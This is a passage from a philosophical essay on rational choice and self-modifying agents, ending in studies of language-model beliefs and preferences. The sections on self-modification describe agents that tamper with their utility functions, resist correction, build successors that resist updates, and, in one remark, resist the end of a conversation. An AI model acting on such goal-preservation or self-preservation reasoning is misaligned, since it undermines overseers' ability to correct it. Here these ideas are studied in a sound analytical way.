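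The essay defends combining evidential choice with thirding, despite the $2 loss. If Beauty could bind herself on Sunday, she would commit to taking only Sunday's bet. If she wakes without having done so, she can no longer change Sunday's bet and can only decide whether to accept bet B. As a thirder, she thinks tails is more likely than heads, and on tails accepting B reduces her loss from $14 to $2. On this view, she shouldn't refuse B just because the two bets together lose money.

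The essay also objects that beliefs should not depend on a theory of choice. Someone unsure whether to choose causally or evidentially would have to adjust her credence in heads to match, although she has learned nothing about the coin. The same problem arises with values. Suppose that, instead of waking one person twice, the researchers make one copy of her on heads and two on tails, and offer each copy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If the copies care about their total winnings, a policy of buying is worthwhile at any price below 67 cents. If they care about their average winnings, the limit is 50 cents. Someone who thinks that betting odds must match beliefs would have to say that caring about the total rather than the average changes how likely tails is. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, accepts that the right decision depends on how such agents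 regard one another, and looks for that decision directly, without calculating probabilities of this kind.

Conitzer (2016), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues that halving can require credences nobody could reasonably hold. Suppose the researchers toss one coin for Monday and another for Tuesday, wake Beauty on both days with no memory in between, and show her only that day's coin. On Sunday, she gives probability 1/2 to the coins matching. If she is a halfer and sees heads, she rules out only the case of two tails. That leaves three equally likely cases, and the coins match in one of them. The same happens if she sees tails. So a halfer knows on Sunday that her credence in a match will drop to 1/3 whatever she sees, while a thirder's credence stays at 1/2.

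An evidential halfer can even suffer a sure loss here, if she thinks she would choose the same way whichever face she saw. On each waking, she will accept a bet that pays $3 if the coins differ and costs $5 if they match, since she thinks they are twice as likely to differ. On Sunday, she will accept a bet that pays $9 if they match and costs $8 if they differ. In total, she loses $1 if they match and $2 if they differ. This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer, whose result assumes that a choice in one situation is no evidence about choices in situations that look different. But that assumption is doubtful for a program that handles both situations with the same code.

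A defender of the ex ante test can answer part of the objection about beliefs. The test constrains only the combination of a person's beliefs and her way of choosing, so someone who is convinced of thirding on other grounds can keep it and choose causally. She faces a conflict only if she is also convinced that she should choose evidentially, perhaps because of Newcomb's problem. She must then give up one of the two views, or accept that she will sometimes act against the plan she would have made in advance.

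## An agent that can rewrite its own goals

An agent that forgets, or runs as several copies, still wants the same things. A program that can edit its own code may come to want different things, because it can replace its utility function as well as its memories. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will protect their goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps pursuing it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made this argument precise and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent values its future.

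### Three ways to value the future

In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. Keeping its present function is one of the options. The agent values an action by adding up the utility it expects from later steps, and its designer can set up this sum in three ways:

- A hedonistic agent scores each later step by whatever utility function it will have then.
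- An ignorant agent scores every step by its present function, and assumes that its behaviour will stay the same whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A realistic agent scores every step by its present function, and foresees how a change would alter its behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets its utility from winning. It discovers a bug that lets it enter a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it has ten games left and each win is worth 1. It will win six games if it keeps trying, but only one if it no longer cares which moves it makes. The three agents value their options as follows:

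| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent enters the command because every later game will then score 1, won or lost. After that, it may care only about surviving and stopping anyone from restoring the old function. The ignorant agent expects six wins either way, so it would enter the command for the slightest advantage, such as an extra second on its clock. It would then win only one game. The realistic agent sees that it would win five fewer games if it entered the command.

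Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, no policy is better than always setting its utility to the maximum. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original utility function, in every situation it actually reaches. Its designer therefore doesn't have to penalize self-modification, and the agent can still rewrite its code to run faster. But the theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program to receive false reports of victory, because that changes what the utility function measures, not the function itself.

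The hedonistic agent performs badly by its first utility function, but that doesn't make it irrational. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss a similar agent, which tampers with the internal counter that measures its progress. They conclude that its makers were mistaken about its final goal, which was always to have a high number on the counter. In the same way, the hedonistic chess program wants a high score by whatever function it has, and it takes an effective means to that end. The ignorant agent is easier to fault, because it wants to win at chess and either has a false belief about what it will do after the change or doesn't use a true one.

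### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational:

1. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means only to goals it has.
2. Once an agent has abandoned a goal, it no longer has that goal.
3. So an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

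This is compatible with the fact that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it. But the chess program is a difficult case for the argument. Its goal is still to win when it enters the command, and entering it gives up five expected wins. Under the standard theory, that choice is irrational, whatever goal the program has afterwards.

The argument is more convincing when a goal lapses without a decision, as when someone gradually loses interest in chess. People can seldom drop a desire just by choosing to, so the question of whether they may hardly arises. For a program that can change its goal with a single command, the change is an act like any other, and its present goal can give it a reason not to make the change. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a weaker conclusion than Omohundro's, finding that even an agent with randomly selected desires has some bias towards choices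 that preserve them.

Designers may not want a realistic agent. If they gave it the wrong goal, it will resist correction. If they meant it to learn its utility function gradually, it will have an incentive to stop learning, because its present function gives it no reason to adopt a different one.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for goals that give an agent no incentive to prevent people from updating them, and no incentive to seek updates either. The paper proposes a test for the second requirement. Wherever the agent would value a situation more with its goal changed than with its goal preserved, the test lowers the higher value to match the other. If this alters which actions are best, the goal gave the agent a reason to tamper with it. Suppose a program can earn 7 by working, or can provoke its operators into updating its goal, which leads to a situation it values at 8 with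 the update but only 6 with its goal intact. Lowering the 8 to 6 makes working the better option, so the goal fails the test. The paper also defines a stricter condition that covers any agents the original agent has an incentive to build, since an agent could otherwise accept updates itself but build a successor that resists them.

Keeping a goal is only a means to achieving it, and a designer can write a goal that the agent gains nothing by keeping. An agent with such a goal isn't irrational for letting people change it.

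### When changing a goal serves it

Even a realistic agent should change its goal if the change itself brings a large enough advantage. The simplest advantage is saving memory. Suppose an agent wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. If it proves the conjecture, it can pursue the first thing without changing its utility function, but it might delete the part about the second to free memory.

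Larger advantages come from how others respond. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that it can be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he pointed out that a threat works only on someone who can understand it and comply. A victim of extortion could therefore protect himself by drugging his brain, having his assets legally impounded, or breaking the hand he uses to sign checks. A secret ballot similarly protects voters, because nobody can prove how they voted.

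In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a robber who tells a man to open his safe within five minutes or watch his children die one by one. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man obeys, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that they can't identify his car. The man swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, then reels about the room inviting the robber to go ahead. Threats are now useless, so the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" because taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is irrational.

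The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies with a story about two people on a desert island who can't hide their dispositions from each other. One always carries out his threats, and he threatens to explode a bomb to enslave the other. The other man escapes slavery by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then, in a lapse of attention, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut.

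Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, but he later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit therefore adds that the disposition once saved the man's life, and that rescuers have just landed, so the man would soon be free if he handed over the coconut. Gauthier's revised view still implies that the man should refuse. Gauthier could instead count only dispositions that benefit the agent at the time of acting. But then it would be rational for the drugged father to burn his manuscripts because he wanted to preserve them, even if the robber had watched him take the drug and needed no further proof of madness. Parfit's distinction between the disposition and the act seems much more plausible.

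A program that can edit its utility function has another way to get these benefits. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which Alice can be nice or mean to an AI. Suppose the AI makes paperclips, and gains ten if Alice is nice and none if she is mean. It promises her a reward for being nice that would reduce its total by three paperclips. Once she has been nice, the AI would do better to keep the reward, so she doesn't believe the promise and is mean. But if the AI first adds a term to its utility function that makes breaking its word as bad as losing five paperclips, and lets Alice see the change, giving her the reward becomes the better option. She is nice, and the AI ends up with seven paperclips instead of none, so changing its goal has helped it achieve the original one.

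Miller and colleagues expect most such changes to happen when the agent expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its utility function. The theorem about realistic agents assumes that an agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. Alice's behaviour does depend on how the agent has modified itself, so this case doesn't contradict the theorem.

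Paying Alice isn't irrational for the AI, because it best serves the goal the AI now has. The drugged father, by contrast, acted against his own goal, since he still wanted to keep his manuscripts. The man on the island could also have refused rationally if he had come to hate submission more than death. A program can get the protection of binding itself by changing what it wants, whereas people mostly have to rely on habit, drugs or self-deception, and may then act against what they want.

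The change has lasting drawbacks, however. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker gives weight to human wishes so that people won't switch it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It searches its own code for anything its earlier self might have hidden there to restore the old goal. Other agents also worry that a program that has changed its goal once might do so again, which gives the program another reason to make its code easier to read.

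They also argue that fierce competition would force rival AIs to give up almost all of their original goals and converge on nearly the same utility function. They take this as a counterexample to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis if the thesis is meant to hold in every environment. It does not affect a weaker form, which requires only that some environment allow each combination of goal and intelligence. Their conclusion also depends on how well agents can read one another, because, as Parfit notes about promises, it may be even better to appear trustworthy without being so.

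### Goals whose terms lose their meaning

A realistic agent judges every possible change by its present goal. That doesn't help if the goal no longer applies to the world as the agent understands it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function may refer to nothing in the new model.

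His proposal is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and apply the old utility function to the result. If φ(t | s) is the probability that the translation assigns to old state t for new state s, then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

To find φ, he searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree as far as possible about what the agent will observe.

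De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation that his program found, and how it would also carry over a second goal, on which the four old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3:

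| New cell | Old counterpart | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore go to the fifth cell, as most people would expect. But de Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might go to the fourth. In the old model, the target cell was both the right end and three steps from the left end, so the agent's preferences never had to distinguish between these descriptions. In the new model, they refer to different cells.

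The standard theory's norms don't determine which description the agent should follow. Either translation gives it a utility function over the five cells, and its preferences can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Its old preferences covered only lotteries over four cells. If the agent had considered a fifth cell possible, it can use conditionalization to revise its beliefs about the corridor, but conditionalization doesn't determine how much it should value a fifth cell.

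Some translations do seem wrong. If the agent responded to the discovery by going to the left end, we would say that it had changed its goal rather than translated it. De Blanc captures part of this judgement by requiring that nearly identical models get a nearly perfect match, and that the match depend on the models' structure rather than on the labels of their states. But a model's structure doesn't show why the goal mattered. The robot should go to the fifth cell if its designer wanted it at the right end because people would need it there, but to the fourth if she wanted it beside a socket three steps from the left end. The agent needs that information about its designer's purpose, however coherent it is.

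De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It starts from random points and makes repeated small improvements, and in the corridor example it reached several different solutions that no small change could improve. He suggests that a programmer could specify utilities for one understandable model and translate them to all the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then never face a crisis, but only because the programmer had already chosen how to translate its goal.

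### Rules that recommend their own replacement

An agent that can edit its utility function may also be able to edit its decision rule. Yudkowsky and Soares use this possibility to test decision rules. In a passage quoted in *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, they write that a theory "is not a strong candidate for the normative theory of rational choice" if, by its own standards, agents should replace it as soon as possible.

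Causal decision theory fails this test if the agent expects to face Newcomb's problem. Suppose it can rewrite itself tonight and will then face two predictors, each right 99% of the time. One will read its program tomorrow, after the rewrite, and then fill her boxes. The other read the program yesterday and has already filled hers. Let p be the agent's credence that this second predictor's opaque box is full. By causal reasoning, the values in dollars are:

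| Program | Predictor who reads it tomorrow | Predictor who read it yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | 11,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |
| Always take one box | 990,000 | p × 1,000,000 |
| Take one box only if the prediction came after the rewrite | 990,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |

The third program is best because tonight's rewrite can cause tomorrow's predictor to put the money in, but it can't affect boxes that are already full or empty. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this successor, which treats the moment of its creation as a cut-off. Any programs it writes later will use the same cut-off date. So a causal agent that rewrites itself does not become a functional one, which would take one box from both predictors if each had modelled its decisions.

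*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares formally define it, fails too. Someone copies an agent and has it play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Chance makes one of them the guard and the other the inmate, and each learns its own role. Their payoffs are:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
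| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

By the formal definition, the guard asks what would follow if its decision function returned "cooperate" for an agent that has learned it is the guard. The inmate's choice is the function's output for a different input, so the guard treats that choice as fixed and does better by defecting, whatever the inmate does. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0 and −1. Before learning its role, an agent that expected this game would prefer a policy of cooperating in either role, which yields 3.5 on average, compared with −0.5 for defecting in both.

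A reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares, in a footnote, prefer a version of their theory that chooses whole policies. Under that version, the agent compares all four combinations of choices for the two roles and chooses to cooperate in both. The essay's author accepted the correction. Wei Dai had repaired updateless decision theory in the same way. The objection therefore applies only to the simpler version of functional theory.

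Passing the test doesn't make a rule correct. The causal agent's successor appears to pass, since it gives every program it writes the same cut-off date as its own, but that date is arbitrary. Suppose two identical causal agents rewrite themselves, one on Monday and the other on Friday, and both later face boxes that a predictor filled on Wednesday after reading their programs. The agent that rewrote itself on Monday takes one box, and the other takes both. What is rational in Newcomb's problem seems unlikely to depend on the day an agent last edited its code.

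Failing the test doesn't make a rule incorrect either. Any plausible theory of rationality implies that the father in Parfit's robbery should stop being rational for a while, so if that refuted a theory, it would refute all the plausible ones. A correct theory may even imply that people should follow a different one, as utilitarianism may. But this doesn't support the other theory. Parfit reports an argument by the philosopher Shelly Kagan that if the first theory is true, a theory that contradicts it is false, and if the first theory is false, its recommendation counts for nothing.

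Why a rule fails matters more than the fact that it does. The father has reason to become irrational because the robber exploits rational people. In the game between guard and inmate, nobody exploits or punishes a way of thinking. The simpler functional rule does badly there because it ignores the connection between the two choices, even though the agent knows that the same program makes both. That is a real fault in a theory meant to take account of such connections.

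Causal theorists say that Newcomb's predictor merely rewards irrationality. Whether they are right determines whether causal theory's failure is more like the father's or more like the simpler functional rule's, and the test can't settle that dispute. Meacham adds that how much self-recommendation matters depends partly on whether we excuse a theory for bad results that only affect agents who can't bind themselves.

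The test is more useful for predicting how an agent will change itself. An agent that follows causal decision theory, can edit its own code, and expects predictors to read that code has a reason to replace its decision rule as soon as it can. Its designer should therefore also examine the rule it would adopt, including how that rule treats predictions made before the change.

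## Large language models

It is disputed whether a large language model has goals. A language model is a neural network that takes a string of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first pre-train it on a very large body of text, adjusting it until its probabilities fit how those texts continue. They then fine-tune it, for example by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it to get higher ratings. The finished model can answer questions and carry out tasks, but it still uses these probabilities to produce its answers one token at a time.

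If "rational" means only that a system does its job well, a good language model is rational. The standard theory's norms, however, apply to beliefs and preferences, so a model without such states would be arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational.

### Whether a language model aims at truth

A model that correctly names the capital of France seems to know the answer, and whoever knows something believes it. *Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists, rejects this quick argument. We can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything. Hofweber and his co-authors grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

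1. A belief is defective if it is false. Other representations are not: someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it does.
2. Pre-training gives a model's internal states a single job, which is to help predict text.
3. A state with that job is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. A simple but false picture of the world could even predict the text better than a true one.
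4. So a model with nothing but pre-training has no beliefs.
5. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, which gives the internal states the further job of representing the world correctly.
6. So a fine-tuned model can have beliefs, and norms of coherence apply to them.

Developers could also supply the aim without fine-tuning, by connecting the model to its surroundings with a camera or by pre-training it on texts they had selected for being true. Texts that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because the aim depends on what the model's states are for.

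The same reasoning explains why coherence matters for some models and not others. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, because the world contains no contradictions. But a purely pre-trained model is trained to predict internet text, which contains many contradictions, so it performs its task correctly when it reproduces them.

The fifth step is open to doubt. Raters reward answers they believe to be true, but they also reward answers for being helpful or concise. A state that leads to a false answer can still be fully rewarded if every rater accepts the answer. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a version of this worry and point out that human perception raises a similar one, since it may connect us only to how things appear.

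The fourth step may prove too much. Natural selection presumably favored brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and false beliefs sometimes help with that. If people can nevertheless have beliefs that aim at truth, it is unclear why a model can't acquire such beliefs by learning to predict text. A defender could answer that human senses have the specific function of providing accurate information, and that nothing in a purely pre-trained model has that function.

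### Degrees of belief from token probabilities

A language model's probabilities concern tokens, while credences concern propositions. To get from one to the other, Hofweber and colleagues look at what the model would say when asked "Is it the case that p?" Let as(p) be the total probability of all the ways of agreeing ("yes", "indeed", "I couldn't agree more") and ds(p) the total probability of all the ways of disagreeing. The model's credence in p is then

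cr(p) = as(p) ÷ (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, other forms of agreement 0.12, and all forms of disagreement 0.08. The remaining 0.20 goes to replies that avoid the question. Excluding those replies, the model's credence is 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.90. Counting only "yes" would give 0.60, which is too low because the model often agrees in other words or doesn't answer.

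The definition leaves out phrases such as "I am quite sure that p", so that researchers can check whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence. It doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to sum to 1, so a model could have credence 0.90 in "Paris is in France" and 0.30 in "Paris is not in France". If the model aims at truth, the usual accuracy argument applies, because some other pair of credences would be closer to the truth whichever sentence is true. The definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it fails for a model that lies.

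Even when a model contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it reasoned badly or faithfully learned contradictory text. To separate the two explanations, the same researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, and the researchers take this as evidence that rational norms have some effect on models. But a system that only imitated its training text would show the same pattern.

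### An argument that next-word predictors must be incoherent

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion:

1. An ideally rational model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they respect what sentences mean. The probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" equals the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?", for example.
2. A next-word predictor spreads its probability over several possible answers, including answers about how likely something is or which option it prefers.
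3. It selects an answer by its probability, either by taking the likeliest one ("greedy" selection) or by drawing one at random.
4. Answers selected in this way are incoherent, so the model is open to Dutch books and money pumps.

In Goldstein's example, A and B exclude each other, and the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are:

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
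|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If we ask about each proposition in a separate conversation, a greedy model answers 30% for A and 40% for B, following the first hypothesis. It also answers 30% for "A or B", because the second and third hypotheses both give that figure and their combined probability is 0.6. The model will therefore pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true and $40 for the same bet on B, and it will sell the same bet on "A or B" for $30. This leaves it $40 down whatever happens, because if it wins $100 on A or B, it owes $100 on the bet it sold.

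Preferences can cycle for a similar reason. Suppose the model ranks three options from best to worst as ABC with probability 0.4, and as BCA, CAB or CBA with probability 0.2 each. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6.

These examples work, but uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee cyclic preferences. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for A, B, C; 0.3 for B, A, C; and 0.3 for A, C, B. The model favours A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with probability 0.7, and A over C with certainty, so a greedy model has no cycle. Goldstein's general condition for incoherent probability estimates likewise requires the hypotheses to disagree in a particular pattern. Random selection is more likely to produce cycles, since the model can follow one ranking in one choice and a different ranking in the next.

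The second premise is weaker for fine-tuned models. Goldstein defends it by noting that human texts vary and that training methods often penalize extreme predictions. But fine-tuning can reward one answer over all others and so push its probability close to 1. A model that gave one answer a probability close to 1 in every comparison would still be a next-word predictor, and all its answers could follow one ranking. Goldstein allows that such a model may be conceptually possible. He has therefore identified a tendency that some kinds of training produce, rather than the architectural limit he claims.

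A model could also escape by violating the first premise. It could assign "A or B" whatever answer its replies about A and B require, even if that answer didn't fit its other probabilities. Goldstein objects that it would then predict text less accurately, because the people who wrote the text often accepted "A or B". He also points out that semantic coherence seems to improve with scale. Some models have learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space but can't name her when asked who was. GPT-4 made this sort of error much less often than GPT-3.

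### From the predictor to the agent

An agent that uses a predictor may be coherent even if the predictor's separate answers are not. Suppose a short program asks the model each of Goldstein's questions thousands of times, sampling each reply at random, and averages the replies. The averages will be close to 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the other two. Goldstein notes that a person unsure which hypothesis was right would settle on these figures, and contrasts this person with the model. The program produces the same figures without changing the model.

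Hofweber's definition can also assign coherent credences to a model whose answers conflict. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". If the model is greedy, it denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B". These answers are inconsistent, but the credences obey the addition rule.

Goldstein replies that these numbers aren't beliefs. Beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a language model selects a string because the string is probable. He admits that a network could contain credences and utilities in its inner layers and use them to set its token probabilities. He also objects that its outputs would still be incoherent, but this objection relies on the premises just questioned.

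Goldstein also considers a single conversation in which the text already contains the model's answers of 30% for A and 40% for B. A capable model will then answer 70% for "A or B". He therefore distinguishes the "agent of the model", which would have to be coherent across all conversations, from the "agent of the context", which exists in only one. A record of earlier answers protects the agent of the context, much as remembering rejected options protects Thornley's agent with preference gaps.

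The Dutch book showed that the academic who paid $60 to trade contracts in a circle was incoherent, because one person with fixed preferences made all three trades. If three agents in three conversations each make one of the trades, each agent may be coherent, just as three people with different tastes may be. But a company that lets many copies of a model spend its money bears the total loss, so it still has reason to want coherence across conversations.

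Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from hostile AI systems. This would work only as long as the systems didn't share a record of their trades. He adds that an agent of the context may resist the end of its conversation, because a successor running on the same network could settle on different preferences.

### Irrational, or not a thinker at all

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, use a model's failures of rationality to argue that it has no thoughts:

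1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence.
2. Thinkers are by their nature rational.
3. So ChatGPT doesn't think.

The argument is valid, but its soundness depends partly on how rational a thinker has to be. People often respond badly to evidence, so the second premise can't require perfection. If it requires only a tendency to respond correctly, as constitutivists say of agents, then the first premise must mean that ChatGPT lacks even that tendency. Occasional blunders don't establish this, especially if the model usually corrects an answer when someone shows it a document that contradicts it.

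Goldstein raises a related doubt. We explain human mistakes by appealing to beliefs and desires that known biases sometimes distort. He thinks a language model's mistakes and successes are both better explained by the fact that it follows its token probabilities. But a lower-level explanation doesn't always replace a higher-level one. Even if neuroscientists could predict someone's every word from the state of her brain, it would usually still be easier to predict her from her beliefs and desires.

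Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare the puzzle to one that social scientists have long faced when studying other cultures, which is when to call strange behaviour irrational. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response, which also help to decide when behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms. On such an approach, we needn't give a single verdict on everything a model does. If it plans a journey well but forgets that a museum is closed on Mondays, it is useful to say that it had a goal and made a mistake. But if it picks the first of two options whatever they are, a mechanical explanation is more useful.

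### Preferences that predict choices but not effort

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues measured how consistent language models' choices are. They gave the models many choices between two outcomes and fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a score, to the results. They assumed that random noise affects each comparison, so a language model usually but not always picks the outcome with the higher score. This line of research has found coherent rankings that differ between models. The rankings include preferences that developers hadn't intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

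Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: lives saved in different countries, lives saved in different religions, animals saved, and political policies. They fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

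They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without knowing which was which. Across 8,400 pairs, the results compare with those of other changes to the prompt as follows:

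| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added an appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility had no effect, and the models produced no better work even with 1,000 lives at stake than with nothing at stake. They were not already doing their best, since asking them to try harder improved the work. Letting them reason before writing essays didn't change the result either.

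The models did worse work when the money went to harmful causes, so its destination affected their work. In this they differed from a conscientious translator, who does equally good work for every client, whatever causes she prefers. But Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. That training may affect how a model carries out a task in a way that the preferences it states in answer to hypothetical questions don't.

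A constructivist treats utility as only a convenient summary of choices, so one that predicts 94% of new choices is a good one. A realist expects utility to be something like the strength of a desire, which should also affect effort. These results count against the realist reading for the models tested, which didn't include the latest and most expensive ones. The rankings may still have some influence outside the original test. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study from 2026, in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused.

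### Consistent about money, inconsistent about position

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk, and the model had to answer at once with a single letter. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on six requirements:

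| Requirement | What the model has to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a higher return at lower risk | 1 | 1 |
| Transitivity | Have no cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 | 1 |
| Continuity | Reach a point of indifference as one portfolio gradually changes | 1 | 1 |
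| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Completeness usually means that an agent can rank every pair of options. A high score here doesn't show that, because an agent with a preference gap would also answer with one of the letters if it had to.

The models were weakest on the two requirements to ignore irrelevant features. Given two identical portfolios, several models nearly always chose the same letter. On the last requirement, a score of 0.122 for a single comparison means that adding an option nobody should want changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

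Buchanan and Foster showed the model each pair of options in both orders and combined the results to remove the effect of position before measuring transitivity. The high scores therefore describe a corrected version of the model's choices. In use, a model normally sees the options in one order. The researchers say the order affects its choice only when the options are nearly equal in value, but a seller who controls the order could still take advantage of every close decision.

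They also fitted a utility function to the choices, V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the return, σ is the standard deviation (both in per cent) and β measures risk aversion. All twelve models' choices were risk-averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. At the lowest β, a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% is worth 6.9, and one with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% is worth about 5.6. At the highest β, the first is worth −1.4 and the second about 4.4, so the preference is reversed.

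The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to adopt particular attitudes to risk. They aimed for β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and the model's choices on new portfolios implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Its reflexivity rose from 0.836 to at least 0.987. This is some evidence that incoherence is not a fixed consequence of next-word prediction, at least for one narrow kind of choice.

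### One ranking, several, or one that depends on the prompt

The usual method of fitting utilities treats every inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, a single ranking with independent noise implies that it will pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the single-ranking assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* by giving seven models every pair from lists of 50 items, varying the wording, the order and the labels. The models had to say which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city was larger, or which isotope had the longer half-life.

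The models broke the condition more often than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model acts as if it drew one of several consistent rankings each time it answered, as a parliament can have cyclic preferences although each member is consistent. They fitted up to five rankings and calculated an effective number, which is lower when one ranking accounts for most of the answers:

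| Model | Sacrifice | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

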